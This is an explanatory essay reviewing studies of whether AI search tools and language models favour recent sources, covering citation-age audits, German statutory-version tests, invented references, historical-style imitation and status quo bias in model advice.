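*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) covers about two million citations collected over six months. Moore and Dunne work for Discovered Labs, a company that measures how often AI tools cite its clients, and their questions were about the markets of 19 business software firms. The median cited page was 5.1 months old for Claude, 6.0 for Google's AI Overviews, 7.8 for Gemini and 8.0 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT cited the oldest pages of the four here, but the newest in the Ahrefs data. The two datasets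 differed in their questions, dates and versions of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's place in the ranking is not fixed.

AI search tools in China cited newer pages when questions were more time-sensitive, as Dong and colleagues had intended search results to do. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 614 questions to the websites and apps of Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. The researchers, who also work for a company, estimated that the number of cited pages halved with about every 39 days of age for highly time-sensitive questions, and about every 68 days for less time-sensitive ones. The tools relied heavily on recent pages even for the less time-sensitive questions, but without a comparison with ordinary search, we can't tell whether they favoured recent pages more than ordinary search does.

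### Comparing pages on the same website

A popular news site may attract many citations and publish many new pages, which would make newness look more important than it is. Two of the studies avoid this problem by comparing pages on the same website.

Chen and Koudas found that pages one standard deviation older than others on the same site received 5% fewer citations. Relevance had a much larger effect than age, as pages with a paragraph that closely matched a question received about 15% more citations.

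Moore and Dunne first found that older pages received about 4% more citations per standard deviation of age. When they split their data by date, older pages received about 25% more citations in the months before April 2026 but 9% fewer in April itself, so they treat the result as unreliable.

Part of the reversal could be due to older pages having had more time to collect citations. A page published in March had only a few weeks before April, while a page from the previous year had the whole period. Within April alone, most pages had about the same chance to be cited. If this explanation is right, the April figure is the fairer one, and it suggests a small advantage for newer pages, though it covers only one month and only business software.

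### Why a younger average is not proof of a bias

A difference of a year in average age can come from very few pages. Suppose Google returns ten pages, nine of them 2.9 years old and one 12.9 years old. Their average age is 3.9 years. If an AI tool returns the same pages but replaces the oldest with one that is 2.9 years old, the average falls by a year, which is about the gap in the Ahrefs data.

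A fall in the average age of the pages doesn't show whether the newer pages are better than the ones they replaced. A tool improves its answer if it replaces a review of a laptop that no shop still sells, but makes the answer worse if it replaces a report of the only randomised trial on a medical treatment.

Ordinary search isn't a neutral standard either, because Google has its own rules for ranking pages by age. If its results are older, Google may be showing too many outdated pages. The AI tools also mostly don't choose from Google's results. Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries. ChatGPT may therefore omit an old page that Google lists because its own search never returned the page, rather than because it rejected it.

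To show that a tool undervalues old pages, researchers would need to record everything its search returned, have experts rate those pages with the dates hidden, and check whether the tool cited newer pages more often than older ones of equal quality. The experts would also need to look for good sources independently, to catch pages the search missed. The audits did neither, and most of them used questions about products and companies, where recent pages are often better.

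### When the right source is an old law

German law provides a better test, because the older text is the right one for some questions. Prior and colleagues compiled 312 questions whose answers depend on which version of a statute was in force on a given date. Gemini 3 Pro drafted 697 questions from six German statutes, and a lawyer and two senior law students rejected more than half, often because the change in the law was only editorial.

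In 115 of the questions, the answer depends on a change in the law made after the models' training cutoff, as with the tenant who objected by email in 2025. The other 197, including the one about the driver's blood sample from March 2017, require a version of the law that no longer applies.

Of those 197 questions, 84 require several provisions at once. In one, an auditor negligently approves a company's false accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The company can claim only €1 million, which was the limit on the auditor's liability at the time. Under today's limit of €1.5 million, it could recover the full amount.

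The researchers tested each model in four settings. In one, the model had no documents. In another, it could use web search. The remaining two used a database with past and present versions of each statute, along with an *as-of-date filter*. Software read the date in the question and removed every version that was not in force on that day. The model named the relevant statute, and the system then found the provisions either by similarity to the question or by letting the model choose from the table of contents. The table shows how often each model reached the right legal conclusion, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash:

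| Questions and model | No documents | Web search | Filter, by similarity | Filter, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Law changed after the cutoff** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| **Old law, one provision** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
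| **Old law, several provisions** | | | | |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

The scores without documents should be read with care, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer and a model can be right by luck. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent changes, but its legal reasoning was not fully correct on any of them. The researchers also told the models to answer only from supplied legal texts and to refuse if these were insufficient, but supplied none in this setting. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 36 of the 197 questions about old law, which lowered its score.

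Web search helped some models much more than others. On the old-law questions with one provision, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the right version of the law in 15% of answers without web search and 63% with it. ChatGPT-5.2 improved from 35% to 45%, and DeepSeek from 12% to 15%. DeepSeek had no search tool of its own, so the researchers gave it short extracts from a Google search. With the filter, DeepSeek applied the right version in about 47% of answers.

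The filter removes the wrong versions before the model can choose one. When the researchers turned it off for a subset of questions and relied on the database alone, accuracy fell substantially. But the method depends on knowing which date counts. If someone signs a contract in 2016 and breaks it in 2019, choosing between the two dates is itself a legal question.

Prior and colleagues tested for recency bias by splitting the old-law questions at 30 October 2014, the midpoint between their earliest and latest dates. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on the more recent questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences in the other settings were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that web search favours recent content and so returns current law too often.

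But both groups of questions depend on laws that have since changed. A tool that always returned the current version would be equally wrong about cases from 2008 and 2020, so a preference for current law doesn't by itself explain why the older cases were harder.

Old versions of statutes may be harder to find online. Germany has no official public database of past statutes in machine-readable form, so the researchers had to use buzer.de, a private website. There are probably law firm articles and news reports comparing the old and new rules for an amendment from 2020, but there may be few for one from 2006. The search tool would then do worse on older cases even if it gave no weight to dates.

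Prior and colleagues call their evidence for recency bias "mixed" and do not claim to have found a robust bias in the models themselves. A test could separate the two explanations by putting every version of each statute in one search index, with the same number of pages about each version, and recording which versions the search tool returns.

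## Do models cite newer papers than researchers do?

Google's results are a doubtful standard for what an AI tool should cite. The reference lists in scientific papers are a more natural standard, because researchers chose them. If a model suggests newer references for a paper than its authors chose, it may have a recency preference.

Several research groups have compared the ages of the papers that models and researchers cite, and their results conflict. One reason is that models invent many references, especially recent ones. Another is that researchers' references vary widely in age, so the same model can seem to favour new work in one field and old work in another.

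### How old are the papers that researchers cite?

The *citation age* of a reference is the number of years between the cited paper and the paper that cites it. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) estimated the mean citation age in 20 fields, using a sample from a database of about 240 million papers. It was 14.9 years in history, 11.5 in mathematics, 9.5 in medicine and 9.4 in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI research that deals with text.

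Across the 20 fields, the share of citations that go to papers more than ten years old peaked in 2019 and had dropped by 2.2% by 2023. In NLP, it peaked in 2015 and then dropped by 12.8%.

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) found a sharper change in preprints, which are papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review. They examined about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. Averaged over four areas of AI, the mean citation age fell from above 12 years in 2013 to below 7 in 2022. Over the same period, it rose from 10.3 to 13.7 years in one area of particle physics and from 14.9 to 17.2 in one area of mathematics.

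Wahle and colleagues worry that researchers are neglecting relevant older work and suggest that reviewers and conferences may favour recent references. Nguyen and Eger think the shift towards newer references happens because AI researchers produce new papers so quickly. Arithmetic shows that growth in the number of papers can cause this shift even if nobody cares about dates.

### How a growing field makes its references younger

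Suppose a field's output grows at a constant rate *g*, and authors choose what to cite at random from everything published so far. The number of papers from *a* years ago is then proportional to e^(−ga), and the mean age of a cited paper is 1/g. That is 20 years in a field that grows by 5% a year and about 6.7 years in one that grows by 15%. Papers more than ten years old receive 61% of the citations in the slower field and 22% in the faster one, although nobody in either field prefers new work.

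When a field starts growing faster, its mean citation age falls gradually. If a field had always grown by 5% a year and then grew by 15% a year for a decade, its mean citation age would drop from 20 years to about 16, and it would keep falling as long as the faster growth lasted.

AI research has grown faster still. The four areas that Nguyen and Eger studied produced about 3,000 preprints in 2013 and 37,600 in 2022, a growth rate of roughly 28% a year. If researchers cited papers at random, nine years of such growth would lower the mean citation age from 12.2 years to about 7.0. The actual mean in 2022 was 6.7. The match is partly luck, because some of the increase probably came from more researchers posting preprints, and AI papers also cite work from slower-growing fields. Still, growth on this scale could explain most of the decline.

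Wahle and colleagues tested and rejected this explanation. They divided each year's mean citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year, and the result for NLP still fell by 10.4%. But this adjustment doesn't remove the effect of growth, because the mean age depends on how fast a field grows rather than on how large it is. In the field that grows by 5% a year, the mean stays at 20 years while the number of papers keeps rising, so the adjusted figure falls every year even though authors cite as they did before.

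Researchers favour recent work more than growth in the literature alone would explain. Fahrbach's estimate that the number of journal articles doubles every 15 to 22 years implies a mean citation age of 22 to 32 years if researchers cited at random. Wahle and colleagues found means of 9 to 15 years. Researchers often have good reasons for this preference, and a model that copied their citation habits perfectly would show it too.

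### References suggested from memory

*How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of a model's references with researchers' own. The team gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of 10,000 journal articles published between 1999 and 2021, mostly in sciences such as medicine, biology and chemistry. For each article, they asked for as many relevant references as the original had. The model had no search tool, so it had to rely on what it had memorised. It produced about 274,000 references, and the team found 43% of them in a database of published papers.

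GPT-4o's references were newer overall than the authors', but the invented ones caused the difference. The real papers it suggested had the same median publication year as the authors' references. Compared with the authors, GPT-4o suggested fewer real papers from before 2000, more from 2000 to 2012, and fewer from the most recent years.

The model differed from the authors much more clearly in how often it suggested highly cited papers. Over 60% of the existing papers it suggested were among the 1% most cited in their field and year, more than twice the share for the authors' references. Since the ranking compares papers from the same year, their age can't explain this difference.

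The test could make the model's references look too new, because the prompt stated the article's year but didn't tell GPT-4o to leave out later work. For an article from 2001, it could suggest a relevant paper from 2008, which the authors could not have cited. This probably did not happen in most cases, since both sets of references peaked in the five years before the article.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, found that models recommended newer papers than those on a list of important work, even when the researchers counted only the recommendations they could verify. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 papers in each of four areas of AI, and compiled a list of 50 important papers in each area, based on citation counts and their own screening. They left GLM-4 out of the main comparison because it performed so poorly. The other two models recommended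 newer papers than those listed in machine learning, reinforcement learning and NLP, but there was little difference in deep learning, a younger area.

The comparison list probably accounts for some of this, because it is based partly on citation counts and older papers have had more time to collect citations. The request also differed from the list's standard. The researchers told the models that they wanted to understand what research in the area is like and asked for 50 "real essays", without asking for the most important ones. Someone who wants to know what a field is like could reasonably want newer papers than someone who wants its classics.

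However, the researchers also treated any recommendation with fewer than 100 citations as false, which must have removed some genuine new papers. Without this rule, the recommendations might have looked even newer.

*The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (Tian, Liu and Bu, 2024), an earlier version of the work, suggests that the models recommended newer papers because their training data is relatively recent, but it does not test this explanation. It also mentions a 2023 study in which Eduard Petiska asked ChatGPT to write literature reviews on ten areas of environmental science. ChatGPT instead favoured older papers with many citations.

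### Older papers, especially for criticism

Researchers cite papers for different reasons, and the reason affects how old the cited papers are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Citing Less Critically*, a study of 1,746 NLP papers from three leading conferences in 2025. The papers contained 132,913 citations in 63,944 sentences.

The researchers removed one of these sentences at a time and asked a model to write a new one and name as many real papers as the original had cited. They gave the model the sentences before and after the gap, the section heading, and the paper's title, conference and year. They tested six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-5.1, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5 72B.

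Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then sorted the original and new sentences into three citation types. A *supporting* citation gives evidence or methods that agree with the paper, a *contrasting* one gives a rival method or a contradictory finding, and a *mentioning* one only gives background. Gemini's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators for 73% of 90 sampled original sentences.

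In one example, a 2025 paper cited a 2024 study to argue that language models fail to use theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, when they make decisions. In place of that citation, GPT-5.1 cited an older paper, from 2023, and wrote that language models can show abilities resembling theory of mind.

The same two differences appeared across the study. The authors contrasted their work with that of others in 19% of their citation sentences, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. The papers the authors cited for contrast were 2.25 years old on average, compared with 2.9 years for supporting citations and 3.1 for mentioning ones. The models' contrasting citations were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the authors', with a gap of 2.9 years for GPT-5.1 and 3.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For every model, this gap was larger than the gaps for supporting and mentioning citations.

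Contrasting citations are hard for a model that works from memory. An NLP paper often uses one to name the method it claims to improve on, which needs to be the latest method. If the model names a well-known method from three years earlier, the sentence still reads well, but it compares the new work with something easier to improve on.

The age gap does not depend much on which model sorts the sentences. When Liu and colleagues used a DeepSeek model instead, the gap was still largest for contrasting citations in five of the six models. The gap also remained when they used only the 12,556 sentences for which the original authors and all six models had each cited at least one paper that Liu and colleagues could find in a database.

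However, this compares the papers a model cited in its own contrasting sentences with those the authors cited in theirs, and these sentences are often in different places. Where the authors had written a contrasting sentence, the model's replacement was also contrasting only 35% to 51% of the time. Relative to their own averages, the models also put more of their contrasting citations in limitations sections than the authors did. If authors cite older work in those sections, part of the age gap comes from where the models criticise other work rather than from which papers they choose.

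The models' preference for famous papers may also contribute, since famous papers are often older. This preference was very strong for supporting citations. But it can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, because their contrasting citations went to papers that were older and less cited than the ones researchers had chosen.

### Papers that the models could not have known

All 1,746 papers appeared after the six models' training cutoffs, so a model could not have memorized the missing citation. But the papers could also cite work that was not in the model's training data.

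Suppose an author writing in 2025 contrasts a new method with four others, two from 2024, one from 2023 and one from 2020. The four have a mean age of (1 + 1 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.25 years, the same as the average in the study. A model whose training data stops at the end of 2023 could cite only the last two, which have a mean age of 3.5 years. Its citations would be 1.25 years older on average, even if it selected papers from its training data exactly as the author did.

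Liu and colleagues checked for this by repeating the comparison with only the cited papers that appeared before 2024. Contrasting citations still had a larger age gap than the other types, by 0.4 years for GPT-5.1 and up to 1.0 years for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5.

These figures are differences between two gaps. GPT-5.1's result would be 0.4 if its contrasting citations were 1.4 years older than the authors' and its other citations were 1.0 years older, but also if those gaps were 0.4 years and zero. The check gives good reason to think that something besides the cutoff makes contrasting citations stand out. It doesn't show how much older the models' citations are when both sides can draw on the same papers, so most of the headline gap of 1.6 to 3.3 years could still come from the cutoff.

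The check may not remove the whole effect either. A paper from late 2023 had little time to attract the discussion that helps a model remember it. For the same reason, models can keep naming a chief executive who has left.

A model with a search tool could find the missing papers. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search for 599 of the sentences but measured only the type of citation. With search, about 10% of its sentences were contrasting, compared with 11% without it. They do not report whether search made the cited papers newer, which would test the cutoff explanation more directly.

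### Why the studies disagree

The three main studies set models different tasks and judged them against different standards:

| Study | Task | Standard | Age of the models' real papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algaba and colleagues | Suggest references for an article | The article's own references, 1999–2021 | Same median year |
| Tian and colleagues | Recommend 50 papers in an area of AI | A list of important papers | Newer in three areas of four |
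| Liu and colleagues | Replace a sentence that cites other work | The authors' citations in NLP papers from 2025 | Older, most of all when contrasting |

The different standards of comparison explain much of the difference in results. Ordinary recommendations look new beside a list of classics because classics are old. The NLP authors, however, cited papers that were on average two to three years old. That is less than half the mean of 6.2 years that Nguyen and Eger found in NLP preprints from 2022, although the two studies used different databases, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A model whose references were five years old on average would seem to prefer old work if compared with these authors, but new work if compared with historians.

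The cutoff matters only for some of the comparisons. Algaba and colleagues tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on articles from 2021 or earlier, so its training data could have included nearly everything the articles cited. The drawback is that the training data may also have included the articles' reference lists. GPT-4o did not copy them often, since only 9% of the real papers it suggested appeared in the list of the article in question.

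The effect of outdated knowledge also depends on the field. A model whose knowledge is two years out of date misses a large part of what NLP authors would cite, but it misses little in mathematics, where cited papers are 17 years old on average in the area that Nguyen and Eger measured.

The study by Algaba and colleagues comes closest to answering whether models prefer newer papers, because the references that papers' authors chose are a fair standard and the cutoff hardly affects them. Among real papers, Algaba and colleagues found no overall preference for newer or older ones. Hou and colleagues also found that model judges had no clear preference for answers with newer citations. But Algaba and colleagues tested only one model, from 2024, and more than half of the references in the test did not match any paper in the database.

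### Models invent recent references more often

Models often invent references when they work from memory. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and checked the 375,440 they produced. Depending on the model, between 14% and 95% were invented.

Models invent a larger share of their references when asked for recent work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten models the same topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and changed only the kind of reference he asked for. The models invented 74.1% of the references when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" ones, and 55.0% when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. A doctor using a model without search would therefore get more invented trials of a supplement by asking for the latest ones than by asking for the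 classic ones.

The two percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Naser also reports how often each model invented references overall, from 11% for GPT-5 mini to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The figure for recent references is higher than all of these rates, perhaps because it covers only some of the prompts. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because all ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for recent work. The difference ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5 mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout.

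Algaba and colleagues found a similar pattern without asking GPT-4o for recent work. The later the year it gave for a reference, the less likely the reference was to exist. Naser suggests this is because famous older papers appear in many training documents, while recent ones appear in few or none. A model that can't recall a suitable paper may still produce a title, authors and a year that look right.

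Gaps in the databases could exaggerate the pattern. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that his method had classed as invented, and 8 turned out to be real. Algaba and colleagues checked 58 such references by hand and found that 5 existed. If databases are slow to add new papers, real recent references will be misclassified as invented more often than older ones.

### How invented references distort citation age

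An invented reference gives a publication year for a paper that doesn't exist. A study's result can depend on whether researchers count these references.

Suppose the authors' references are ten years old on average, and so are the real papers a model cites. If 43% of the model's references are real and the invented ones are dated six years back on average, the mean age of all its references is 0.43 × 10 + 0.57 × 6, or about 7.7 years. The model then seems to cite work 2.3 years newer than the authors do, even though the real papers it cites are just as old on average. This could explain why Algaba and colleagues found newer references overall but no difference in the median year among the real ones.

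Removing the invented references creates the opposite problem if the model invents recent references more often than older ones. Suppose a model produces 100 references, 50 of them recent. If 30% of the recent ones and 60% of the older ones are real, 15 recent and 30 older references remain, so the recent share falls from half to a third. A model that favours recent papers but reproduces them less accurately could therefore look neutral or even biased towards older work. The equal medians that Algaba and colleagues found could hide such a preference.

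The same problem affects the results on contrasting citations. Liu and colleagues left out every reference they couldn't match to a database, which was 18% of DeepSeek V3.2's references and 60% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. They then had a model with web search examine 100 of the unmatched titles from GPT-5.1. It found that 21 belonged to real papers that the matching had missed, and 51 referred to real work but gave an inaccurate title. The other 28 were completely made up, compared with 73 of 100 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

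Nearly three quarters of the references the study discarded for GPT-5.1 pointed to real work. If GPT-5.1 garbles the titles of new papers more often than old ones, the discarded references were newer than those the study kept, and the study overstates the age of the papers GPT-5.1 chose. Comparing only sentences where every model had at least one match does not fix this, because it still drops the unmatched references in those sentences.

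A study could avoid both distortions by reporting the age of all references, the age of the real ones, and the share of references from each publication year that are real. It could also correct garbled titles before discarding any references. Models should invent fewer references with search switched on, which would make the comparison easier, but the search tool would then also affect the age of the papers they cite.

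Researchers' citations are also becoming a less reliable baseline for judging models. Xu and colleagues found that 87% of the researchers they surveyed used AI tools in their work. They also checked 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security, and found that the share with at least one invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Invalid citations show only some of models' influence, because a real paper that a model suggested looks the same in a reference list as one the author found. If NLP researchers took some of their 2025 references from models, comparing their citations with models' citations understates how much the two would differ if researchers chose on their own.

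## Do models undervalue old arguments and ideas?

A reference list shows which works a model mentions, but not how it rates the arguments in them. A model could cite Aristotle accurately and still rate his reasoning lower because it is more than 2,300 years old.

### Chronological snobbery

In the 1920s the writer C. S. Lewis argued for years with his friend Owen Barfield, who had taken up anthroposophy, a spiritual teaching that involved gods, an afterlife and meditation. Lewis objected that it was medieval, which he meant as an insult, but Barfield convinced him that this was not a valid objection. Lewis called his mistake *chronological snobbery*, by which he meant accepting the outlook of one's own age without question and assuming that an idea is wrong because it has gone out of date.

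Lewis suggested finding out why people gave up an old idea. If someone refuted it, we should be able to say who did so, where, and how conclusively. If people merely lost interest, that isn't evidence either way about whether the idea is true. The test removed one bad reason for rejecting anthroposophy but didn't supply a reason to believe it, and Lewis never accepted it.

He also concluded that the present, like any other period, must have its own illusions. They are most likely to lie in assumptions so common that nobody attacks or defends them. A language model trained mostly on recent text could easily learn those assumptions. Barfield thought that readers were becoming less patient with old work. The entry *Chronological Snobbery*, on a website about him, quotes his remark that for books, senility now sets in at about ten years.

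Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, criticised historians for a related habit of sorting people of the past into those who helped progress and those who hindered it. These "whig" historians, named after a British party that championed Parliament and Protestantism, held that Martin Luther and the Protestants fought for modern liberty while Catholics resisted it. Butterfield thought it better to see the modern world as a product of their clash that neither side may have wanted.

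Butterfield thought that people usually make this mistake when they shorten the story. Specialists who study a period closely see how complicated it was. A general historian has to leave most of that out, and a convenient rule is to keep whatever matters to the present. A model that condenses centuries of debate into a paragraph also has to leave most of it out, and could follow the same rule.

Lewis was concerned with whether an old idea is true, whereas Butterfield was concerned with why people held it. Butterfield wanted historians to explain why people in the sixteenth century persecuted one another, which they can do without approving of the persecution. Similarly, a model can describe an old view fairly and still reject it.

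Trusting an idea because it is old is the opposite mistake. Doctors bled their patients for some 2,000 years, and for most of that time nobody made a comparison that could have shown whether it helped. Lewis's questions also apply here if we ask who tested the idea and how thoroughly.

### When an argument's age is relevant

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. This depends only on how the premises connect to the conclusion, so an argument's age doesn't affect its validity.

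But a premise about the world can go out of date, as "most people live in the countryside" has, or turn out to have been false all along. An old date is therefore a sign that critics may have found a false premise, even if the argument looks flawless.

Beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart, provides an example. In the early twentieth century, as Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, point out, people often explained it as a fungal disease. Someone at the time could have argued:

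1. A fungus in stored rice causes beriberi.
2. Removing the cause of a disease prevents the disease.
3. Therefore, removing the fungus from stored rice prevents beriberi.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Beriberi comes from a lack of vitamin B1, which millers remove when they polish rice. Lewis's questions have clear answers here. In the 1890s the Dutch doctor Christiaan Eijkman found that chickens fed polished rice developed a similar disease and recovered on unpolished rice. His successor Gerrit Grijns proposed in 1901 that polished rice lacked an essential nutrient, and chemists isolated the vitamin in 1926.

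Even in this case, the newer text is not always better. A 1910 book wrongly blamed a fungus, although Grijns had published a better explanation in 1901.

Other old arguments have no premise of this kind. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume argued that past experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, because any such proof already assumes that it will. No later discovery has refuted any of his premises, and philosophers still disagree about how to answer him. A model therefore has no reason to rate this argument lower because of its age.

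An argument's age is a good reason to look for objections to it, but a poor reason to reject it without finding any. If a thorough search finds none, that is stronger evidence for an old argument than for a new one, because critics have had longer to expose a false premise.

A model is well placed to look for objections to an old argument, because its training text contains much of the later criticism. If it rejects the argument as outdated, it should be able to name the premise that failed.

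### Misreading an old text is not the same as looking down on it

In a talk reprinted in Christianity Today as *Great Divide*, Lewis said he would very much like to hear any ancient Athenian, even a stupid one, talk about Greek tragedy, because the Athenian would instinctively know things that modern scholars have to work out. Lewis felt that he read as a native the old texts that his younger listeners had to read as foreigners.

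A test of how well a model understands old texts doesn't show how highly it rates them, because a model can misread a text it rates highly or understand one it rates poorly.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* tests whether models understand when the US Supreme Court has overruled a decision, which means declaring that judges should no longer follow it. The study includes a decision only if a majority of the Court explicitly overruled it, so the questions have exact answers. However, overruling a decision only settles what the law is, and the earlier judges may still have reasoned well. The Court also overrules recent decisions. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), it overruled two of its own decisions from 1987 and 1989.

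The researchers gave five models the full text of each later decision, typically about 17,600 words long, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. A model had to name all of them to score. This table shows the two models that did best overall, by the date of the later decision:

| Date of the later decision | Pairs of cases | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1810–1881 | 17 | 35% | 65% |
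| 1882–1953 | 65 | 54% | 72% |
| 1954–2025 | 154 | 82% | 75% |

GPT-5 named the right cases in 6 of the 17 oldest pairs and 127 of the 154 newest, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Gemini named them in 11 of the oldest pairs and 115 of the newest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So not all capable models read nineteenth-century judgments poorly. The researchers blame archaic legal terms, unfamiliar citation styles and a lack of older texts in the training data, but they didn't test these explanations separately.

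Prior and colleagues cite this study as a test of recency bias and report that accuracy fell as the gap between the two decisions grew, but the researchers grouped the pairs by the year of the later decision, not by the gap. The study also can't show whether models prefer newer cases, because the later decision wins in every pair and a model that always sided with it would not be penalized. The researchers also didn't ask the models whether the older decision was well argued.

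### Can models write as people in the past did?

Historians use the word "anachronism" for two faults (Jardine 2003). One is putting something in the wrong period, like the clock in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. The other is describing the past in terms of what came later, such as calling Magna Carta the source of our constitutional liberties. Butterfield objected to the second, and insisted that Magna Carta was a feudal document with feudal meanings.

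In a 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year, and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to estimate when a text was published, most often dated GPT-4o's continuations to the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead of one didn't help. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the period's style well, though its writing was less coherent.

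The researchers then *fine-tuned* (further trained) GPT-4o mini on about 200 period passages. They had chosen topics that people now understand differently, such as sunrise on the moon, which a 1913 writer imagined in rich colours because nobody had seen photographs of a world without air. Expert readers saw four unlabelled answers to each question and had to pick the authentic one. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o mini's 4%. Random guessing would have given each about 25%.

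Up to a fifth of the answers, depending on the model, also contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", followed by a modern fact. These disclaimers describe the past using later knowledge, which no one writing in 1914 could have had.

Newer models write much better imitations. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 on questions of knowledge and inference. It scored 71 on writing passages that could have appeared in a particular setting, compared with 26 for GPT-4o. The researchers set the scale so that authentic passages averaged 90.

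GPT-6 Astra could match the style of a given year to within about four years on average, but the newest models still tend to caricature the past. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where people of the time would not, and the women can be exaggeratedly pious. Reasoning models were better at recognising period writing than at producing it. When researchers showed them their own weak answers beside authentic ones, they picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time.

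A model's caricature of an old argument could give readers a low opinion of the argument, though it isn't evidence that the model undervalues it. If a student asks a model to present a Victorian argument and gets a parody, the student may reject a weaker argument than any Victorian made. Butterfield warned against dismissing the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas as a fool because one of his sentences sounds strange to modern readers.

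People writing in the same period can also disagree, so a date doesn't identify a single point of view. One question in *Chronologic* asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official who wrote a famous memorandum in favor of English-language education in India, was to the rise of Western education there. It asks for the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had led the way, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay's memorandum. A British government report of 1882 gave Macaulay the credit. A model that gave a single "view at the time" would leave one of these accounts out.

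Old prose could also count against an argument even when a model interprets it correctly. Underwood and colleagues measured the probability that several models assigned to authentic period answers compared with wrong or modern-sounding ones. Models trained mainly on modern text sometimes did worse than random guessing, because they assigned higher probability to modern wording. This may be partly because other language models wrote many of the wrong answers. The study didn't test whether this affects how models rate arguments, but if a model judge rewards probable wording, it could give an old argument a lower rating for its style.

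### Why favouring an existing policy is different

One recent result seems to contradict the idea that models prefer whatever is new. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović at the University of Waterloo reported in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* that chatbots favoured policies already in place. The models supported going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it already existed and 34% of the time when it was new, according to the university's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

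ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the method and gives one example in which a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

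The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. Each version appeared once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. Differences between the chatbots explained only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so the tendency wasn't due to one unusual model. But there was no strong sign of it in advice on recipes or home heating.

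Some of the effect could come from a tendency to answer "no". *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) examined models' advice on moral dilemmas. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models favoured doing nothing more often than people did, and leaned towards "no" even when rewording the question made "yes" the equivalent answer. A chatbot that answered "no" to both turbine questions would reject the new pause and keep the existing one, regardless of its view about the birds. Asking whether to *keep* the pause would separate the two explanations, because the chatbot would then have to answer "yes" to preserve the policy.

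An earlier paper, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), found a preference for the status quo that a habit of saying no can't explain. Simulated people chose among four ways to divide a budget between highways and car safety, and the researchers varied which one the prompt described as the present budget. All the models tested favoured whichever option was described that way, GPT-4o less than the others. People show a similar preference. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout lower when it was a plan than when it already existed. Models may have learned the tendency from human writing.

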